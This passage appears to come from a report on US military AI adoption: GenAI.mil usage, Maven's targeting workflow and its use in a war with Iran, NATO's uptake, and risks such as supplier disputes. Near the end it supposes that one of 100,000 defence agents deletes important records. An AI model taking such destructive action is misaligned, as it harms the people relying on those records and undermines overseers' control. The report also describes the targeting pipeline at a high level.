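Most of the documented uses are office work. Early users praised the portal for writing memos, making slides and drafting recommendations for awards, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some service members doubted it could do much more. Michael cited job descriptions and a report to Congress, which he said took five hours to draft instead of 200. OpenAI expected staff to use ChatGPT to summarise policies, review contracts and draw up checklists, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.

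Some of this work influences decisions. An official who reads an AI summary of ten proposals may never learn of a weakness it omits, even if she makes the choice herself. But Michael said that GenAI.mil's users were average employees, not the forces fighting under Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The portal's user numbers are therefore poor evidence of how often AI advises commanders.

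The agent figures are even harder to interpret. Edwards reports over 100,000 custom agents in July, but the Department of War had already announced "hundreds of thousands" in June. Many of these may be saved instructions for a chatbot, such as a template for travel forms, rather than true AI agents. Far fewer may still be in use than were created, as happened with the expert systems of the 1980s.

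Moving old software to GenAI.mil can also raise the portal's user count. In June the department announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, an existing AI search tool, to the portal. Someone who had used GAMECHANGER for years would then count as a GenAI.mil user without using AI any more than before.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven is much closer to operational decisions. The department started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the company Palantir now develops the project's main software, the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS, the software combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map. AI models that recognise objects draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses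 one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

The number of Maven users has grown quickly, though the latest total is an estimate. In May 2024 the army awarded Palantir a contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five major commands, according to Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). A year later Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS uses this to infer about 80,000 users in 2026. At that rate, Maven would have more users than the department has staff by early 2029, so growth will have to slow before then.

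All the combatant commands, which run US operations by region or function, had Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). But a command can have the software even if only a small part of its staff uses it.

The Marine Corps shows that access to AI can be much wider than its use. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training event. That is around 3% of the Corps' roughly 200,000 members, including reserves. An agreement dated 1 October then opened the system to every command. The Marines also moved their routine situation reports to a Maven application, so some users may only be filing reports.

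The best-documented operational use is in the war with Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. They had struck more than 2,000 by the end of the fourth day. The rate fell to roughly 330 targets a day after the first day, probably because planners had prepared many of the first targets before the war. The supply of aircraft and weapons must also have limited the pace. These figures don't show how much of the speed was due to Maven.

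Officials disagree about what the software contributed. Terrill reports that defence officials say they used Maven to identify the 2,000 targets as well as to bomb them. But Michael said in June that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help decide when to strike and with what. On his account, people made the more important choice, which was what to strike. Both accounts could be partly true if people chose fixed targets such as bases in advance and Maven helped find vehicles that moved during the fighting.

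People also check the labels and order the strikes, but how carefully they can do so depends on how much time they have. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one team reviewed them all, an approval could be little more than a click, which would make Maven almost an agent in practice. If ten teams shared the work equally, each would have about 14 minutes per target, and more if commanders had approved many of the targets before the war.

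### Maven at NATO headquarters

NATO's Allied Command Operations bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025. It planned to start using the system within 30 days, according to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopaedia article. NATO's usual planning cycle takes several years. NATO could move faster this time because US forces had already tested and used the software.

The 30-day plan was a target for first use. CSIS confirms that NATO allies now use Maven but doesn't say how many users there are. The US record suggests that widening use takes longer. The United States took about two years to go from a contract for five commands to use in all of them. Stanley said in September that allies often lacked the resources, experience and scale of the US forces. Smaller armed forces might therefore get Maven only a year or two after the United States but take much longer to train most of their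 headquarters to use it.

### What could break the trend

An order can cause a jump in use that makes ordinary adoption curves unreliable. Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, or 2.7% of its 3 million staff. Two months after GenAI.mil opened, a million people had used it, or 33%. A logistic curve through those two points would have put the share at 90% by April, but it was still about 50% in May. The jump happened because the department opened the portal to everyone, which it could do only once.

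Orders to use AI can also lead units to use it only to comply. Under the January strategy, the department may adjust the funding of exercises that do not meaningfully include AI. A unit could protect its budget by running an AI planning tool during an exercise while its officers continued to use their own plan. A future defence secretary could also drop the policy, though some choices are harder to reverse. In March, for example, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a formal programme with its own long-term funding by the end of September (Bloomberg, 2026).

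The military can lose an AI system it already uses because of a contract dispute. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the department's classified networks, and its Claude model powered Maven's language features. In early 2026 the department wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required defence contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

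In August a federal judge ruled that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless", according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The dispute had also kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but the portal's user numbers kept rising because staff could use Google's Gemini. Maven was more exposed. Michael said the department had relied on a single AI supplier on its classified networks and could not easily switch. User counts would hardly reflect the damage, because an analyst who could no longer ask Maven questions in ordinary language would still log in to look at the map.

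Since then, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Having several suppliers protects the department from losing all its models in one dispute. That protection is weaker if the suppliers all object to the same use, such as weapons that attack without a human decision.

Safety incidents could also interrupt use. A defence intelligence official told Washington Technology that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible. Suppose one of 100,000 agents deletes important records, and officials don't know how many others have the same fault. If 100 inspectors each checked 20 agents a day, they would need 50 working days to check them all, and the department might have to switch off every agent in the meantime. After a mistaken strike, by contrast, commanders might keep Maven but require a second person to check every target. The number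 of users would then stay the same or rise, although the software would save less time.

An incident at a developer could also delay the department. If OpenAI withholds a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, Hegseth's 30-day limit never starts because the model has no public release date. The department could meet the deadline for every released model and still wait months for a better one. Stanley has opposed an industry slowdown, calling it "unilateral disarmament", but private companies decide when to release the models his office depends on.
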